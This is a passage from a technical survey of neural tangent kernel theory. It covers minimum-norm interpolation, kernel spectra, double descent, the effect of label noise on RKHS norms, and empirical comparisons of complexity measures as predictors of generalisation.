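where k(x) and K hold the kernel values as before, I is the identity matrix, and y₀ lists the untrained network's outputs on the training inputs. If K has an inverse, exp(−tK) shrinks to zero as t grows, which leaves

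f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − y₀).

The second term is the minimum-norm interpolant of the residuals y − y₀, so gradient descent fits the data by adding to the initial function f₀ the correction with the smallest RKHS norm. The initial function remains, however rough it is. Some researchers remove it by pairing each neuron in the last hidden layer with a copy that has the same incoming weights and the opposite output weight, which makes f₀ zero everywhere.

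### Why training finds the shortest vector

Gradient descent finds the shortest vector θ − θ₀ that fits the training data, even though the squared error includes no penalty on length. Every update is a weighted sum of the training inputs' feature vectors, so their total, θ − θ₀, is too. By the argument behind the representer theorem, no other solution is shorter.

The redundant feature map (x, x) from the first section shows this on a small scale. The model is θ₁x + θ₂x, and the only training example has input 1 and label 2. Starting from (0, 0), every update points along (1, 1), so training stops at (1, 1), the shortest vector that represents 2x. Starting from (50, −50), which also computes the zero function, training stops at (51, −49). The final weight vector has a much larger norm, about 71 instead of 1.4, but the weights moved by the same (1, 1) and compute the same function.

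In a linearised network, the squared distance that the weights move is (y − y₀)ᵀK⁻¹(y − y₀), which is also the squared RKHS norm of the correction. Weight decay penalises the weights' distance from zero rather than from their initial values, and it would treat the two solutions in the example very differently.

### When the kernel stays fixed

The kernel of a real network changes as its weights move. Golikov and colleagues explain why the change can vanish with width, using a network with one input and m hidden neurons,

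f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢφ(wᵢx),

where φ is the activation function and all weights start at a typical size of 1. Each derivative carries the factor 1/√m, so each weight moves by about 1/√m. With a million neurons, a typical weight moves by about 0.001 and changes the output by about a millionth, but a million such changes can add up to 1. The network can therefore fit the labels while every weight stays almost where it started. Its NTK is an average over the neurons, so it barely changes during training. By the law of large numbers it is also close to a fixed limit that does not depend on the random initial weights.

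Width alone does not guarantee that the kernel stays fixed during training. Practitioners usually drop the factor 1/√m and start the output weights at a size of about 1/√m. The untrained network then behaves the same way, but the same gradient descent changes its output weights by order 1, far more than their initial values. Golikov and colleagues show that the initial kernel then grows in proportion to the width and cannot be expected to stay fixed. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) likewise attributes the difference between fixed and moving kernels to the combination of initial scale, learning rate and width.

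With the right scaling, the kernel converges for a broad class of architectures, including recurrent networks, residual networks and transformers. The exact formula for the trained network also requires training with squared error. A nonlinear output layer can make the kernel change during training, however wide the network is.

### The two-layer ReLU kernel and its spectrum

For a two-layer ReLU network with normally distributed initial weights, the limiting NTK has a closed form. Bietti and Mairal write it as K(x, x′) = ‖x‖‖x′‖κ(u), where u is the cosine of the angle between the inputs and κ(u) = uκ₀(u) + κ₁(u), with

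κ₀(u) = (π − arccos u)/π,

κ₁(u) = (u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))/π.

The value κ₀(u) is the share of the neurons active at one input that are also active at the other. The function κ equals 2 for inputs in the same direction, 0.94 at an angle of 60 degrees, 0.32 at a right angle and 0 for opposite directions.

On the unit sphere in p dimensions, the eigenfunctions of this kernel are spherical harmonics, which generalise the sine and cosine waves on a circle. Their degree k corresponds to frequency. Bietti and Mairal prove that the eigenvalues fall like k⁻ᵖ for even k, so the squared norm of an even-degree harmonic with mean square 1 grows like kᵖ. On the circle, where p = 2, this matches the growth for the periodic kernel with s = 1 in the first section. In ten dimensions, doubling a large even degree multiplies the squared norm by about 1,024.

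The functions with small norm are therefore those made up mostly of low-degree harmonics. If the network has no bias terms, the eigenvalues are zero for odd degrees from 3 upwards, so the space contains no functions with components of those degrees. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (Geifman et al., 2020) proves that adding a bias makes every eigenvalue positive.

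The eigenvalues also determine the order in which gradient descent learns the components. Fitting a component with eigenvalue λ takes a number of steps proportional to 1/λ, so a harmonic of degree k takes about kᵖ steps. Stopping early leaves the components with small eigenvalues mostly unfitted, which keeps the norm below that of the full interpolant.

### Training one layer or both

If training changes only the last layer, the kernel is κ₁ alone. Its feature map does not expand distances, whereas the full NTK's feature map is not Lipschitz. But the full NTK gives rapidly varying functions smaller norms than κ₁ does. The table compares the two kernels on the sphere, using the results of Bietti and Mairal. The last two rows concern even functions, and the last row omits a logarithmic factor.

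| Property | Last layer only | Both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of the eigenvalues with degree k | At least as fast as k to the power −(p + 2) | k to the power −p |
| Growth of a harmonic's squared norm when a large degree doubles, p = 10 | At least about 4,096-fold | About 1,024-fold |
| Order of bounded derivatives that guarantees a finite norm | p/2 + 1 | p/2 |
| Growth in norm needed to halve the error bound for a Lipschitz target, p = 10 | 32-fold | 16-fold |

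Bietti and Mairal found the same trade-off for convolutional kernels, in an experiment on deformed digits similar to their earlier one. For small deformations, the distance between feature vectors tended to grow faster under the NTK than under the last-layer kernel. This is consistent with their theory, in which the NTK's bound on that distance grows with the square root of the deformation's size rather than in proportion to the size. They expect the NTK's larger function space to help when data are plentiful, but a smoother kernel or stronger regularisation may work better when data are scarce.

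### The same functions as the Laplace kernel

The Laplace kernel's eigenvalues on the sphere also fall like k⁻ᵖ. Geifman and colleagues concluded that its RKHS contains the same functions as the RKHS of a two-layer ReLU NTK with bias, and proved that the RKHSs of deeper networks' NTKs contain at least these functions. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, showed that the deeper networks' RKHSs contain no other functions.

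The proof compares the two kernels' power series in u, which have non-negative coefficients on the sphere. The n-th coefficient is at most a constant multiple of n^(−3/2) for the NTK and decays at exactly that rate for the Laplace kernel. A large enough multiple of the Laplace kernel therefore exceeds the NTK in every coefficient. Subtracting the NTK from this multiple gives another kernel, which implies that every function in the NTK's RKHS also belongs to the Laplace kernel's.

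Extra layers thus change the norms of functions, but not which functions have a finite norm. In one setting that Chen and Xu analyse, the high-order coefficients of a network with L hidden layers grow as L(L + 1), while the kernel's value at identical inputs grows as L + 1. Relative to the kernel's overall size, the high-order terms therefore have ten times as much weight with ten hidden layers as with one. This agrees with what Geifman and colleagues observed, that deeper NTKs are more sharply peaked, like a Laplace kernel with a smaller bandwidth.

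Geifman and colleagues also found that the two kernels performed almost identically on real datasets. For fully connected ReLU networks in the kernel regime, depth therefore seems to add little beyond what a one-line formula from ordinary statistics provides. If deep networks succeed because of their depth, the explanation has to involve the architecture, such as convolutions, or training outside this regime.

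### A measure computed from the data

In the kernel regime, the norm of the trained function depends only on the training data and the initial outputs, so one can compute it before training. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses this norm to bound the test error.

They study two-layer ReLU networks in which only the first layer trains and the initial weights are small enough for f₀ to be negligible. For inputs of length 1, the limiting kernel is uκ₀(u)/2. If H is its matrix on the n training inputs, the weights move by about √(yᵀH⁻¹y) in total. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the output, the average loss on new inputs is then, with high probability, at most

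√(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n)

plus a term that shrinks with n. The result follows the Rademacher argument in the section on generalisation. Here K(x, x) = 1/2, so functions of norm at most λ have complexity at most λ/√(2n). Doubling this and setting λ to √(yᵀH⁻¹y) gives the bound, and the width of the network does not appear in it.

The bound is small for many simple targets. If the labels are (β·x)ʳ for a unit vector β, where r is 1 or an even number, Arora and colleagues prove that √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3r, whatever the number of examples or input dimensions. With 10,000 examples, the bound is at most 0.085 for r = 2 and 0.85 for r = 20. This growth is linear in r, much slower than the growth for harmonics, because (β·x)²⁰ is close to zero on most of a high-dimensional sphere, whereas a harmonic has mean square 1.

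To see how the measure separates true labels from random ones, split y into its components along the eigenvectors vᵢ of H:

yᵀH⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢᵀy)²/λᵢ.

Arora and colleagues used two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images per dataset. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. This is why networks fit random labels more slowly. With step size η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along an eigenvector vᵢ with eigenvalue λᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ. After 100 steps, 0.003% of the error remains if ηλᵢ = 0.1, but 90% remains if ηλᵢ = 0.001.

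They then replaced a growing share of the training and test labels with random signs, and trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons on each resulting training set. The measure rose with the share of random labels and almost matched the trend in the test error.

The measure yᵀH⁻¹y is better at ranking sets of labels than at predicting an error rate. Every diagonal entry of H is 1/2, so yᵀH⁻¹y averages at least 2n when the labels are purely random signs. Putting 2n into the bound gives 2, which is uninformative, as it should be for labels that nobody can predict. If only a share q of the labels is random, the same calculation gives at least 2√(2q − q²). This reaches 1 at q ≈ 13%, when only about 7% of the labels are wrong and a good classifier could still do well.

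The theorems also require enormous networks. The theorem on training speed needs a width that grows as n⁷, where n is the number of training images. For 10,000 images, that is 10²⁸ neurons, ignoring other factors. The experiments therefore suggest that the measure is useful even for networks much narrower than the proofs require.

Kim, Lozano and Yang (2020), in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks*, dispute the assumption of small initial weights. They argue that because training keeps the weights close to their initial values, it must also keep the outputs close to their initial values, which are near zero. This objection is doubtful because many tiny changes in the weights can add up to a large change in the output, and the kernel here does not depend on the scale of the initial weights. Their revised bound replaces y with y − y₀, which matches the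 exact solution above and does not require the initial function to be small.

### Images relabelled by the kernel

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, tested whether the NTK of an ordinary-sized network predicts which tasks are hard for that network to learn. For each task, they relabelled the CIFAR-10 images with the sign of an eigenfunction φⱼ, with eigenvalue λⱼ, of the network's initial NTK. The eigenfunction classifies every image correctly and has squared norm 1/λⱼ, so the tasks get steadily harder for the kernel as λⱼ falls. They trained several architectures, from small to large, on these tasks, along with the linearised version of each.

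Ranking the tasks by accuracy gave much the same order for the networks and their linearised versions, and the accuracy of both fell as the eigenvalue fell. The ResNet-18 also took longer to fit the later eigenfunctions, and its weights moved farther. But the linearised models were much more accurate than the networks on these tasks.

On other tasks, the networks did better than their linearised versions. In one set, a plane through the input space separated the two classes, and the researchers used the NTK to predict which orientations of the plane would be easiest to learn. Convolutional networks followed the predicted order but were far more accurate than their linearised versions. Another task was to separate the first five categories of CIFAR-10 from the last five. Some networks had a large advantage, mainly with larger training sets. With fewer examples, the weights moved less and the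 linear approximation was more accurate.

The gaps arise because the kernel changes during training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured how well a function f aligns with a kernel K by averaging f(x)K(x, x′)f(x′) over pairs of inputs. Training increased the kernel's alignment with the target far more than with other functions. For example, when they trained LeNet on the 500th eigenfunction, the alignment with that eigenfunction grew most, while the relative alignments of the others changed little.

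They then trained three models on the 400th eigenfunction: a ResNet-18, its linearised version with the initial kernel, and a linear model with the trained ResNet-18's kernel. The model with the trained kernel fitted the labels much faster than the linearised version, but its test accuracy was much lower and about the same as the ResNet-18's. Within a few epochs, the kernel had adapted to the training labels in a way that did not generalise to new images. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 categories, by contrast, the kernel's change during training greatly improved some models' test accuracy.

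A small norm under a trained kernel does not guarantee good generalisation, because the margin bound requires a kernel chosen before seeing the labels. If training aligns the kernel with the labels, a function can fit them with a small norm under the final kernel and still generalise poorly.

Alignment is also an imperfect substitute for the norm. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove that a function of mean square 1 has a squared norm of at least 1 divided by its alignment. A poorly aligned function therefore has a large norm, but a well-aligned function can also have a large norm. For example, if 99% of the function's mean square lies on an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1 and the other 1% lies on an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.000001, its alignment is 0.99 and its squared norm is about 10,000.

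### Optimal rates for smooth deep networks

*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the kernel guarantees to deep networks of finite width. It covers fully connected networks with smooth activations such as tanh, trained on the squared error with a fixed output layer. After T steps of size η, the mean squared difference between the trained network's outputs and those of gradient descent in the RKHS of the infinite-width NTK is at most of order (ηT)⁴/m. Here m is the network's width, and the bound ignores logarithms and factors that depend on depth and input dimension. Keeping the bound small during longer training therefore requires a wider network.

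Results for kernel methods then carry over to the network. The error beyond the unavoidable noise falls as

n to the power −2β/(2β + γ),

where β measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the kernel's eigenvalues fall. When β is at least 1/2, the target lies in the RKHS. The rate is minimax-optimal, which means that no method can achieve a faster one for every target of this kind.

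If β = 1/2 and γ = 1, the excess error falls as 1/√n. The number of training steps grows only as √n, so the theorem describes early stopping rather than training until the network fits noisy labels perfectly. The required width grows as n^(5/2), which is 10 billion neurons per layer for 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example at each step, requires a width of order n³.

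In simulations with five input dimensions and widths from 64 to 512, wider networks moved less from their initial weights and followed the kernel predictions more closely. Zhou and colleagues analyze only the kernel regime and leave substantial feature learning, in which training changes the network's internal features, as an open problem.

### How far practical networks leave the kernel regime

Feature learning is common in practice. Bietti and Mairal point out that neurons in the early layers of image networks move during training to detect useful patterns such as edges, and that a fixed kernel cannot explain this. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) also concludes that the NTK is inadequate as a general theory of deep learning.

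How far a network departs from the kernel regime depends on its size and training. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) measured the size and effective rank of the NTK, roughly the number of directions in feature space that matter, in networks of different widths. Below a transition width, the effective rank grew predictably with width, which suggests active feature learning. Above it, networks approached the kernel regime. The transition may come at larger widths with other architectures or bigger training sets, so the width found in this study is not a general threshold.

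Large learning rates can make the kernel change more. Gradient descent with large steps often reaches the "edge of stability", where the loss surface is about as sharply curved as the step size allows. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) shows that training there increases the kernel's alignment with the target. The supporting theory covers two-layer linear networks and partially extends to two-layer ReLU networks.

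Whether a network stays in the linear regime also depends on how long it trains. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) tracks the NTK of networks fitted to data on the proton's structure. Networks with a narrow spread of initial weights began in a linear regime and left it only after enough training, when their hidden layers saturated. The kernel's eigenvectors then changed, so a measurement early in training could miss the change.

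Fine-tuning may be closer to the kernel regime. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) describes earlier evidence that the weights of many pre-trained models move little during fine-tuning, which keeps the linear approximation accurate. Experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that this is because pre-training aligns the kernel with the pre-training task, so the target functions of similar tasks should have small norms and require little further movement. The relevant kernel is then the pre-trained network's, not the one at random initialisation.

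For transformers trained from scratch, *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives matching upper and lower bounds on performance that are tight only when the kernel stays close to its initial value. If the kernel aligns with the target, the network could improve faster than these bounds suggest. A theory that included this effect would need an equation for how the kernel changes, a description of the final kernel's RKHS, and generalisation bounds for a kernel that changes during training.

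## Tests of whether the norm explains generalisation

If a small RKHS norm explains why a function generalises, functions with smaller norms should make fewer errors on new inputs. Researchers can check this for kernel methods, and for networks with a random, fixed first layer, because they can compute the norm or something close to it. Among functions that fit the same training set exactly, those with smaller norms have had smaller test errors. But when the training set grows or its labels become noisier, the norm can increase greatly while the test error barely changes or even falls.

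### Double descent

In the textbook account, test error first falls as a model gets larger, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that the error often falls a second time, a pattern they called double descent. Their main model was

h(x) = a₁φ₁(x) + … + a_Nφ_N(x),

where each feature φₖ is a wave with a random, fixed frequency, and training sets only the coefficients. As the number of features N grows, these functions approximate the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel more and more closely. When N exceeds the number of examples n, many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues then took the set with the smallest sum of squares, as a stand-in for the function of smallest RKHS norm.

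The model was trained on 10,000 MNIST digits with varying numbers of features. As the number of features grew, the test error first fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit every label and could not classify new digits at all. The norm of the coefficients peaked at the same point. With more features, both the norm and the test error fell, and the error dropped below its previous minimum. The Gaussian kernel method, which corresponds to infinitely many features, did better than the model with any finite number of features. The same pattern appeared on four other datasets of images, speech and text.

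With exactly as many features as examples, usually only one set of coefficients fits the data, and those coefficients may be large. Extra features allow more ways to fit the data, some with smaller coefficients. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points and random ReLU features, the norm fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve looked much smoother.

Those two figures include a factor of √N, which makes them comparable with an RKHS norm. The kernel is the average of φₖ(x)φₖ(x′) over the N features, so a function's RKHS norm is √N times the norm of the smallest coefficient vector that represents it. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues do not mention this factor for the MNIST results, so part of the fall in the norm after the peak may come from omitting it. The effect is modest, since quadrupling N halves the coefficient norm of an unchanged function, and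 it cannot explain the peak.

They saw a similar error curve when they trained every layer of a network with one hidden layer. With 4,000 digits and ten classes, the error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden neurons. They consider this compatible with the idea that training favours small norms, but they measured only errors, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about the norm.

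For clean labels, there is also a theorem. Suppose the labels are the exact values of a function h* in the Gaussian kernel's RKHS, and the inputs are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube. With high probability, any function h in the RKHS that fits the labels then differs from h* at every point by less than

A · exp(−B(n/log n)^(1/d)) · (‖h*‖ + ‖h‖),

for some positive constants A and B. The minimum-norm interpolant has the smallest ‖h‖ and therefore the best guarantee. But class labels jump from one value to another, and no function in a Gaussian RKHS does that, so the theorem does not cover ordinary classification.

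### A model with an exact formula

Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, study a simpler model in which one can calculate both the norm and the error. The target is a sum of D waves with random coefficients whose squares add up to 1 on average. The learner sees noisy values of the target at about n of D points and fits them with p randomly chosen waves, using the smallest coefficients if there is a choice. The error is the squared distance between the true and fitted coefficients. Let a = n/D and b = p/D, and let σ² be the total noise variance over all D points. As D grows with a and b fixed, the error for p > n approaches

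1 − 2a + (1 + σ²) · a(1 − a)/(b − a).

It is infinite at p = n and falls as p increases. The last term is the average squared norm of the fitted coefficients, so for any model large enough to fit the data exactly,

error = 1 − 2a + squared norm.

The table gives some values without noise.

| Observations n | Waves fitted p | Squared norm | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4D | 0.5D | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.4D | 0.7D | 0.8 | 1.0 |
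| 0.4D | D | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.8D | D | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the first three rows the data are fixed, and the error falls by exactly as much as the squared norm. The last row has twice as many observations. The squared norm doubles because the fitted function has to reproduce more of the target, yet the error falls by two-thirds. Ranking models by norm therefore orders them correctly by error for a given amount of data, but can reverse the order when the amount of data differs.

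Xu, Shen and Zhao note that models with fewer waves than observations may do better when there is a lot of noise. According to their formulas, this happens only when the noise variance exceeds the total size of the signal, and the best small model then fits no waves. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (2025) relates the expected test error directly to the norm of the weights rather than to the number of parameters.

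### How label noise inflates the norm

The main evidence against the norm comes from Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*. They prove that fitting noisy labels with a Gaussian kernel requires a very large norm. Suppose the inputs lie in a bounded region of d-dimensional space, and the input does not always determine the label. With high probability, any function f in the RKHS that fits all n training labels with margin at least t then satisfies

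‖f‖ > A · exp(B · n^(1/d)),

where A and B are positive constants that depend on t. The training method makes no difference.

The proof uses the fat-shattering dimension V, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. V is the largest number of points at which functions in the class can go above or below chosen levels by at least a fixed amount γ, in every possible combination.

1. Since some labels are random, no function can have a margin of t on every new example. The average loss on new examples therefore stays above some positive constant, although the training loss is zero.
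2. For all functions with norm below R, the gap between the two losses is at most of order γ + √(V/n). If γ is small and the gap does not shrink as n grows, V must be at least proportional to n.
3. For the Gaussian kernel, V is at most of order (log(R/γ))ᵈ, because these functions are so smooth that a much larger norm adds little flexibility. For V to reach a multiple of n, R must grow exponentially in n^(1/d).

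Most norm-based guarantees contain a power of ‖f‖ divided by a power of n. Under this theorem, that ratio grows without limit as n increases. Some other bounds depend on the norm only through its logarithm, but Belkin, Ma and Mandal know of none that applies to exact interpolation.

The theorem is strongest in low dimensions. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples raises n^(1/d) from 32 to 100 when d = 2, but only from 1.15 to 1.20 when d = 50. The predicted growth is therefore slight for high-dimensional data of realistic size unless B is large, and the experiments matter more than the theorem.

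In the first experiment, the inputs had 50 dimensions and the first coordinate separated two classes almost perfectly. Belkin, Ma and Mandal trained Gaussian kernel classifiers until they made no training errors. Adding 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, but the test error was about 1%, which they give as the best possible. With 10% noise, the test error was slightly above the best possible. Fitting the labels exactly, instead of stopping once every training example was classified correctly, increased the norm further without affecting accuracy.

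When the classes overlapped, so that even the best classifier would get 15.9% of examples wrong, additional noise hardly changed the norm. This fits the theorem, since the labels were already noisy. Real data behaved similarly. Adding 1% noise increased the norm considerably on MNIST, whose labels are mostly unambiguous, but even 10% made little difference on TIMIT, a speech dataset with much less certain labels. Test accuracy on both declined gradually as noise was added, at about the rate expected of an optimal classifier.

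A comparison of kernels supports the same conclusion. The table shows how many passes through the data an accelerated form of stochastic gradient descent needed to reach zero training error.

| Dataset | Laplace, true labels | Laplace, random labels | Gaussian, true labels | Gaussian, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 7 | 20 | 873 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 21 | 46 | 1,066 |
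| TIMIT | 3 | 4 | 7 | 22 |

Gradient descent is slowest to fit the components with the largest norms, so the long training times suggest that fitting random labels requires a much larger norm with the Gaussian kernel than with the Laplace kernel. Yet the two kernels had similar test errors, even with noisy labels.

*Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) argues that these experiments make it implausible, if not impossible, that bounds on the gap between training and test error can explain the results. If 80% of MNIST labels are replaced at random, for example, even a perfect classifier would get 72% of the noisy test labels wrong, while guessing would get 90% wrong. For a classifier with no training errors, an informative bound would have to lie between those figures. Bounds with loose constants cannot be that precise, whatever measure of complexity they use.

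### Why a useless bound can go with a good choice

The Laplace kernel exp(−|t|) on a line shows how minimising the norm can select a reasonable function even when the norm is huge. Between neighbouring training points, the minimum-norm interpolant f satisfies f″ = f. With labels of +1 and −1, f keeps its sign between neighbours that share a label and crosses zero exactly halfway between neighbours that don't. The sign of f at a new input therefore matches the label of the nearest training point.

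Suppose the true label is +1 everywhere on an interval of length 1, and noise flips 10% of the labels of n evenly spaced training points. The interpolant is wrong on about 10% of the interval. If the test labels are equally noisy, its error rate is 18%, compared with 10% for the best classifier. These rates do not depend on n. Belkin, Ma and Mandal mention the nearest-neighbour rule as a rare method that fits its training data perfectly but is still guaranteed, with enough data, to have at most twice the best possible error.

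However, the norm keeps growing. Two neighbours with opposite labels require a slope of 2n over a length of 1/n, which adds about 2n to the squared norm. There are about 0.18n such pairs, so the norm is about 0.6n. The table compares the test error with the middle term of the margin bound, ‖f‖/√n, at margin 1.

| Training examples | Norm | ‖f‖/√n | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 19 | 18% |
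| 100,000 | 60,000 | 190 | 18% |

The bound is uninformative and gets worse with more data, but minimising the norm still rules out far worse functions. For example, a function that is −1 almost everywhere, with a narrow spike up to +1 at each correctly labelled point, would fit the same labels but be wrong on nearly every new input. Its norm would be more than four times that of the minimum-norm function.

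### The gap between the bound and the error

*Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (Yang, Bai and Mei, 2021) calculates how far norm-based bounds can be from the true error. Such bounds usually rely on uniform convergence, which limits the largest difference between test and training error over a whole class of functions, including functions that no training method would choose.

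The analysis covers random-feature networks and builds on an exact formula for the test error in *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019). The inputs are uniform on a sphere and the target is linear. The numbers of examples, features and input dimensions go to infinity at fixed ratios. The class consists of all functions whose norm is at most slightly above that of the minimum-norm interpolant. The table shows how each quantity changes with r, the number of examples per input dimension, when there are very many features. For noisy labels, the three error figures exclude the unavoidable error.

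| Quantity | Clean labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolant | Constant | Grows as r |
| Largest gap between test and training error in the class | Falls as 1/√r | Grows as √r |
| Largest test error of any interpolant in the class | Falls as 1/r | Constant |
| Test error of the minimum-norm interpolant | Falls as 1/r² | Falls as 1/r |

When the labels are noisy, using 100 times as much data makes the uniform bound ten times larger, while the interpolant's excess error falls to a hundredth of its previous value. With clean labels the bound shrinks, but much more slowly than the error. The bounds predict the effect of width better. As the number of features grows, the norm, both bounds and the true error all approach their limits at the same rate.

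The third row of the table shows that a nearly minimal norm does not always guarantee good predictions. One of the examples considers functions whose squared norm is at most 1.5 times the minimum, so their norm is at most about 22% above the smallest possible. With noisy labels, some of these functions fit the data perfectly but have an excess error that does not vanish as the amount of data grows. If f is the minimum-norm interpolant and g is another interpolant, then ‖g − f‖² = ‖g‖² − ‖f‖², which here can be as large as half of ‖f‖². Noise makes ‖f‖² grow with the amount of data, so g can be further from f.

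The formulas depend on some unproved assumptions about random matrices. Yang and colleagues found the growth rates by fitting lines to the formulas' numerical values, and they expect other models to have different rates but similar qualitative behaviour.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

In one dimension, with a smooth target and noisy regression labels of variance σ², the Laplace interpolant is close to a straight line between neighbouring points, so its average excess squared error stays at about ⅔σ² however much data there is. In the high-dimensional model of Yang and colleagues, the excess error goes to zero. They also cite work by Liang and co-authors showing that kernel interpolants can generalise well in high dimensions.

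They attribute the difference in their model to the nonlinear part of the activation function, which acts like a hidden penalty on the norm. The kernel can be written as a sum of powers of the cosine between two inputs. In 784 dimensions, the cosine between two random inputs is typically about 0.036, and its square is 0.0013. The higher powers therefore add almost nothing to the similarity between different inputs, but they contribute fully to each input's similarity to itself. This makes the kernel matrix close to a linear kernel matrix plus a multiple of the identity. Kernel ridge regression penalises the norm by adding the same kind of term.

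The interpolant is thus close to a smooth ridge-regression fit plus a narrow spike at each training input that fits the noise in that input's label. The spikes make the norm large, but new inputs are almost never close enough to one for it to affect the prediction. This is another reason the norm can be a poor predictor of the error.

Adding a second kernel to a smooth one could create the same effect in one dimension, if the second is so narrow that it is almost zero between any two training inputs. Whether minimising the norm works with noisy labels therefore depends on both the kernel and the dimension.

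### Large comparisons of complexity measures

For ordinary deep networks, most of the evidence concerns other norms. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and tested over 40 complexity measures. Their main set had 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks, one for each combination of seven settings, such as depth, width, dropout and batch size, with three values per setting. They trained the networks to about the same training loss so differences in fit would not explain the results.

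Each measure's score is its Kendall rank correlation with the gap between test and training error. The correlation is 1 if the measure ranks the networks in the same order as the gap, −1 if it reverses the order and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The second score below averages the results of changing one setting at a time, so a measure is less likely to score well just by tracking a single setting such as depth.

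| Measure | Overall score | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance of weights from their initial values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Weight norm | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Fisher–Rao norm (a lower bound on the path norm) | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, best version | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The path norm multiplies the weights along each path from input to output, squares these products, adds them up and takes the square root. Rescaling weights between layers leaves it unchanged. Sharpness measures how much the training loss can rise when the weights change slightly.

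Networks with larger spectral bounds tended to generalise better, the opposite of what the theory suggests. Deeper networks and networks trained with more dropout had larger bounds but smaller generalisation gaps. The upper bound on the RKHS norm also grows with the spectral norms, but it is too loose for us to infer much about the RKHS norm itself from this result.

A measure can do well on average and still fail in particular cases. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) compared pairs of CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks that differed in one setting, and tested whether each of 24 measures predicted which network had the smaller generalisation gap. Each measure was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings. Norm-based measures did better than others when the learning rate changed, and the path norm again did well on average. But in small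 networks, some measures based on Frobenius norms increased with the size of the training set, although more data generally reduced the error.

Dziugaite and colleagues use support vector machines to explain why a norm can predict error without causing it. The norm of the classifier's learned weights gives a bound on its error, but doubling those weights changes none of its decisions. The norm reflects how the training method and the data interact, so it can stop predicting error when either changes.

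### Newer comparisons

Zhang and Louis (2025) found in *Position* that the path norm, one of the better measures in the earlier studies, can fail to track test error. They trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. When they reduced Adam's learning rate tenfold, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as they added data. The test error barely differed between the three versions.

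The norm one measures may not be the one that training keeps small. In linear regression, the sum of absolute weights keeps growing with the number of examples if training minimises the sum of squared weights, but levels off if training minimises a norm closer to the sum of absolute weights. The RKHS norm could have a similar problem if one computes it with a kernel unrelated to how the network was trained.

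A PAC-Bayes bound that does not use the trained weights did much better. It is based on the probability that a network with random weights fits all the training labels. The bound correctly ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty, rose steadily with label noise and was close to the actual error. Zhang and Louis compute it with a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at different inputs vary together according to a kernel.

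This bound is closely related to the RKHS norm. For regression, the negative logarithm of the labels' probability density under a Gaussian process is half the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolant plus a term that depends only on the inputs. The classification bound uses the probabilities of label signs, so it is not a function of that norm. It also does not account for how training changes a network's features, and it gives the same value for every optimiser.

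In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired measures of sharpness with measures of complexity. They predicted that a network scoring lower than another on both would have a smaller generalisation gap, and counted how often this prediction failed. Suitable pairs worked well across a range of architectures, optimisers and datasets, though some cases remained unexplained. Complexity measures based on the network's function gave more reliable results than those based on its weights.

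The function norm used here is the size of the network's class scores on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average score. It is close to an L² norm and does not measure smoothness. The result therefore supports looking at the function instead of the weights, but it does not support the RKHS norm in particular. *Flatness After All?* (2025) likewise focuses on measures of the loss surface's curvature, using small networks.

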